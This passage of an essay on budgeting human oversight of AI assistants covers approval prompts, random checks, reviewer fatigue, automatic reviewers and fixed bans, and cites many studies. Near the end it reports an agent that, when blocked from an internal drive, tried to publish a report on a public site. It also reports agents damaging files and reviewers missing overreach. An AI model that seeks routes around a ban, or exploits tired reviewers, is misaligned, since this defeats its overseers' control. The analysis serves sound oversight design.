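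The same paper describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the instruction file no longer matched the project's code. Agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, agents followed the code 91% of the time, up from 4%. Ruth's firm could likewise tell its assistant to follow current practice on travel bookings. The firm should not do this for payment approvals, where a habit of skipping approval may be what the rule is meant to prevent. If staff keep overriding a policy, the assistant should report this to the person who owns the policy.

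### Write the policy first or let it grow?

The firm could write out its whole policy before anyone uses the assistant, or start with a page and add rules as cases arise.

A rule written before the first case can prevent the first error, and a group recovers the time spent writing it sooner than one person would. Ruth would need more than seven years of travel to recover the time spent on a table of hotel prices, but 50 people who each travel twice a year would recover it in about eight weeks. A written policy also gives employees a common reference when they correct the assistant.

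People seldom foresee every case. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), one participant wrote an access rule for "guests", changed it to "friends", and then narrowed it to friends on an approved list after a test case involved a friend of a friend. A longer policy also gives an agent more to overlook. Software projects seem to let their policies grow. Zarzycki found that 82% of instruction sets had changed after their creation, though an edit doesn't prove that an error prompted it.

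Building a policy case by case has a weakness, because people often propose a rule with one case in mind and don't discuss what it would do in others (*PolicyCraft*, 2024). Martin did this when he told the assistant to pay every invoice immediately. Before the assistant applies a correction to the whole firm, it could run the new rule on last month's cases and show the policy's owner which decisions would change. A list of ten payments without approval would reveal the problem in Martin's rule before any money left the account.

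Whether to write a rule in advance or teach it through corrections depends on how much damage the first error would do. If a rule takes 15 minutes to write and there is a one in ten chance that the firm will ever need it, writing it in advance is worthwhile when the first error would do more damage than losing 150 minutes of work. Rules on payments, dismissals and personal data easily meet that test, while most rules on e-mail style don't. For most firms, the best start is probably a short policy that covers legal duties, approvals and irreversible actions, and names an owner for each rule. Employees can teach the assistant the rest through corrections.

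## How much oversight to budget

Each correction takes an employee away from other work, and so does each question the assistant asks. Multiplying the number of these interruptions by the cost of each gives a budget. If an interruption takes Ruth a minute, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing, and she values her time at $30 an hour, each one costs $0.50. Just answering a prompt can be much quicker. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, but they had no other work to return to.

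### When to interrupt

Suppose the assistant is about to take an action that has probability *p* of crossing one of Ruth's limits, and crossing it would cost her *L* dollars. Acting without asking costs her *pL* dollars on average. Asking costs her *c* dollars and avoids the loss if she answers correctly. The assistant should therefore ask when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*.

| Loss if the action crosses a limit | Ask when the chance of that is above |
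|---|---|
| $20 | 2.5% |
| $200 | 0.25% |
| $2,000 | 0.025% |

If the assistant is 98% sure Ruth would agree, it can order headphones that cost $20 to send back, but it needs to be much more certain before it books a $2,000 holiday that she can't cancel.

The assistant can also decline without asking, which costs Ruth something only if she would have said yes. If a needless refusal costs her $5 and the assistant is 95% sure she would object, declining costs her $0.25 on average, half the cost of a question. If an unwanted action costs her $20, the assistant should act when the chance that she would object is below 2.5%, decline when it is above 90%, and ask in between.

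The rule leaves out the value of an answer in later cases. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ruth objects to shops keeping her phone number, each breach would cost her $20, and ten shops will ask for the number this year. The expected loss at one shop is $0.20, less than the $0.50 cost of a question. If Ruth would notice the first breach and object, the assistant wouldn't repeat it, so it is still right not to ask. If she wouldn't notice, the assistant would repeat the breach at all ten shops, and the expected loss would rise to $2, four times the cost of the question. Questions are therefore most valuable when they are about limits whose breaches Ruth wouldn't notice.

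### Accuracy against coverage

An assistant can apply the rule only if it has some idea how likely it is to be wrong. Wu and colleagues built a permission predictor that gives a confidence score with each prediction, so the assistant can decide the cases where the score is high and pass the rest to the user. They tested this with the full predictor and with each of its two parts. These are the results for 100 requests.

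| Predictor | Errors if it decides all 100 | Requests it decides when cautious | Errors among those | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with collaborative filtering | 15 | 26 | 1.5 | 74 |
| Collaborative filtering alone | 17 | 27 | 1.1 | 73 |
| Language model alone | 16 | 19 | 1.9 | 81 |

Collaborative filtering made the most errors overall, but its confidence best predicted when it was right. An assistant still can't rely on it alone, because it can't handle new kinds of data.

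With the full predictor, the user answers 74 questions to avoid about 13.5 errors, or about five and a half questions per error. At $0.50 per question, avoiding an error costs about $2.75. That is a low price for keeping a passport number from a stranger, but a high one for letting a film service learn someone's favourite genre. About ten of the 15 errors are needless refusals, which usually do less harm than false grants.

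Using a single confidence threshold wastes the user's attention. The assistant could decide about film preferences when it is fairly sure, but ask about passports even when it is very sure. Wu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different users and subjects, and no automatic decisions on the types of data people disagree about most.

### Checking the cases nobody complained about

When an assistant is confidently wrong, it acts without asking, and Ruth can't object to a result she doesn't see. She can find these errors only by checking actions that seemed fine, so she needs to know how many to check.

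Suppose a share *r* of the assistant's actions cross a limit. The chance that *n* randomly chosen actions include no violation is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 actions. So a user who checks 300 random actions and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For small *r*, it takes about 3/*r* checks with no violations to show with the same confidence that the rate is below *r*.

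| Violation rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | about 12,000 |

The last row is the threshold for a $2,000 loss. No user will check 12,000 actions, so an assistant's record alone can't justify letting it make such decisions. A single violation also increases the number of checks needed. If Ruth found one, she would need about 475 checks to support a violation rate below 1%.

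The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many tasks the assistant does, which favours organizations. Ruth's firm produces 15,000 tasks a year, so 300 checks cover 2% of them, or six per employee. Ruth's own assistant does only 300 tasks a year, so she would have to check every one. She might settle for 60 checks and a rate below 5%.

The sample should include requests the assistant declined, since Ruth seldom hears about those otherwise. It also has to be random. If she checks only purchases because they are easy to find, she learns nothing about how the assistant handles mail. 300 random checks will probably miss a situation that arises once in 500 tasks, so she should also review every irreversible action outside the sample.

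All this assumes that Ruth recognizes a violation when she looks at one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes made an error the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the difference must be time spent fixing the error.

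If Ruth notices 39% of the violations she looks at, 300 checks that find no violations rule out only a violation rate above 2.5%. She may learn more from 60 careful checks than from 300 quick ones.

### Dividing a year's attention

Ruth has to divide her attention between four jobs: teaching the assistant her limits, correcting it on exceptions, updating it when her limits drift, and checking its decisions at random. The attention that teaching needs depends on how many limits she has, how large their rule classes are and how well other people's answers predict hers. It falls almost to zero once the assistant has learned the main rules. Exceptions need more attention if her limits vary a lot with context, and they come up slowly because unusual cases are rare. Drift needs more as the assistant stores more limits and as her life changes more often. The attention that random checks need depends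 on the error rate she is willing to accept, and it doesn't fall as the assistant improves.

Here is a possible budget for Ruth, with one minute for each message or check.

| Job | Assumption for the first year | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learning | 19 errors, the most her original limits can cause | 19 min | 0 min |
| Exceptions | one a fortnight, then half as many | 26 min | 13 min |
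| Drift | 12 old bans to confirm and four changes to report | 16 min | 16 min |
| Random checks | 60 actions | 60 min | 60 min |
| Total | | 121 min | 89 min |

Only the figure of 19 comes from a theorem. The other figures are guesses that a user could replace. The total is small, at two hours a year. Checking takes up half of that time in the first year and two-thirds in the second, and users are most likely to skip it because nothing prompts them to do it.

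### Does attention hold up?

Data from coding agents give reason to doubt the budget's assumption that a minute of Ruth's attention is worth as much in December as in January. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

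Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users switch to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, is consistent with this. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and more often objected after it had finished, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Stepping in this way works for errors that users can see, but most of Dissanayake and colleagues'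 participants missed the hidden ones.

Some people turn off approval prompts because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, but without it, those users could have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, it might show a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

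A careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do exercise judgment when a decision seems to need it. Only a test with known violations can show whether users are paying attention to the prompts or approving them out of habit.

Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine prompt, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer it was comparing people with, and the testers were working on a mock project where a bad command couldn't hurt them, so people may do better with their own files. The decline is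 still striking, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since the testers missed about 83% of the commands even when they were fresh.

Attention also fades over weeks. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 people install phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Some apps asked for alarming permissions, and participants could cancel the installation. At first, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning rejected 55%, and those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than users of coding agents see. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some participants may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms.

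Rare violations may also be easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when 1% did. If reviewing an assistant's actions resembles searching images, Ruth's checks will become less reliable as the assistant improves and violations become rarer.

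This effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one helped. In that one, they inserted short runs in which targets were common and told people how they had done. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Ruth's firm could do something similar by adding invented violations to a batch of checks and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

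Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this some support. Their participants dealt with 28% of the hidden errors in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, although practice may also have helped. Participants were more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that last figure comes from only six people. Still, the best time for Ruth to check a few silent cases is probably right after she catches the assistant in an error.

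In a firm, it also matters who does the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks before they tire, and not assigning checks to anyone who benefits from the output they approve. Martin wants his team's invoices paid on the day they arrive, so he shouldn't check the payments.

### What a routine approval is worth

The rule for interrupting assumed that Ruth always answers correctly. If she catches a violation only with probability *d*, a question prevents a loss of *pLd* on average, so the assistant should ask when *p* is greater than *c*/(*Ld*).

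| Chance that the user catches a violation | Ask about a $20 loss above | Ask about a $2,000 loss above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| 60%, as when Yan's participants approved every action | 4.2% | 0.042% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 18% | 0.18% |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts in that test | 50% | 0.5% |

An assistant should ask a tired user fewer questions, but the danger remains when it stops asking. If the threshold for asking is high, Ruth can't rely on being asked before a serious error, so she needs another safeguard.

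Asking more questions can make the user less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and no real person tires on such an exact schedule, but Anthropic's and Vance et al.'s figures make some decline likely.

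A habitual yes also teaches the assistant little more than silence does. If one in ten proposed actions is forbidden and Ruth catches 13.6% of those, her approval lowers the chance that an action is forbidden only from 10% to 8.8%. A no is better evidence, because people don't refuse out of habit when yes is the easier answer.

Some systems nevertheless learn from approvals as if each were a considered decision. *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in, treats a 95% approval rate as a sign that the user wants fewer check-ins and stops asking about low-risk plans. It keeps asking about security-sensitive files, whatever the user seems to prefer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and so isn't evidence that the user wants the system to decide the same way in future.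 Ruth's assistant can check its inference by asking, "You've approved six messages to your sister. Shall I stop asking about her?" Yan proposes rules like this, limited to one recipient and subject to the user's confirmation.

The difference between plans and prompts suggests another way to save the user's attention. Before a trip, the assistant could show Ruth one summary with the hotel, the price and the details it plans to share, instead of eight separate prompts. She would probably read the summary more carefully than the eighth prompt.

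An automatic reviewer can take over part of the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each risky action against the user's messages and blocks it or lets it through. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. An earlier version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. An automatic reviewer can therefore protect Ruth from deleted files more easily than from a message to her brother-in-law, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know her.

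### Ask early or spread the questions out?

An answer that Ruth gives in January applies to twelve times as many of the year's tasks as the same answer given in December. The assistant also learns the most from her first answers. Each of a user's first eight or so decisions reduced the errors of Wu and colleagues' predictor more than four times as much as a later one did.

However, Ruth can't answer well about situations she has never thought about, and a long questionnaire encourages her to say yes without thinking, which makes her answers worthless. Rest seems to restore attention. In Vance et al.'s statistical model, people who took a break of at least a day were as likely to reject a risky app as they had been about 29 warnings earlier. Ruth can't use that estimate to decide how long the breaks should be, because it is very imprecise and concerns app warnings rather than an assistant's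 questions.

How much oversight to budget also depends on how people tire. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of doctors ignoring computer alerts: overload from too much work and too many uninformative alerts, and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Asking a user ten different questions in one sitting risks a little overload and almost no desensitization. Desensitization is the main risk when the assistant asks the same question every Tuesday.

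Asking early is easier to justify for a short first round of questions than for anything beyond it. The assistant might start with eight to ten questions about limits that come up often, would cause serious problems if broken, and divide other users evenly. After that, it could ask only when a real case passes the threshold, and save other questions for an occasional short list. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a brief countdown during which the user can cancel, which requires almost nothing from Ruth if she has no objection.

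### Where a fixed ban is cheaper

For some limits, neither schedule is good enough because the first error may do too much harm. Plaut and colleagues proved that an assistant that must avoid irreparable harm has to keep asking indefinitely unless there is some pattern to learn. But even asking indefinitely won't protect Ruth if she starts answering out of habit.

Suppose four forms a year ask for her passport number. If the assistant asks her each time, answering uses $2 of her time a year. If a fixed ban makes her type the number herself, which takes two minutes, that uses $4. If approving the wrong form could lose her $2,000, the ban is worth the extra $2 as long as it prevents at least a 0.1% chance per year that she does so absent-mindedly. For an action that comes up every day and that she nearly always allows, a ban would cost far more than it saves.

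People seem reluctant to commit to a fixed rule, even when a ban would have no downside. In Yan's experiment, no assigned task required access to private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked every unnecessary request and nothing useful. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

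Anthropic has built fixed bans into auto mode. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which makes them much less likely to approve it without thinking. Organizations can add their own bans.

A ban also has to cover other ways to get the same result, because agents look for them when blocked. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked it. Yan tested a language model that uses tools' names and descriptions to decide which ones a user's ban covers. It missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Ruth can best protect the few things that must never get out by keeping them where the assistant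 can't read them.
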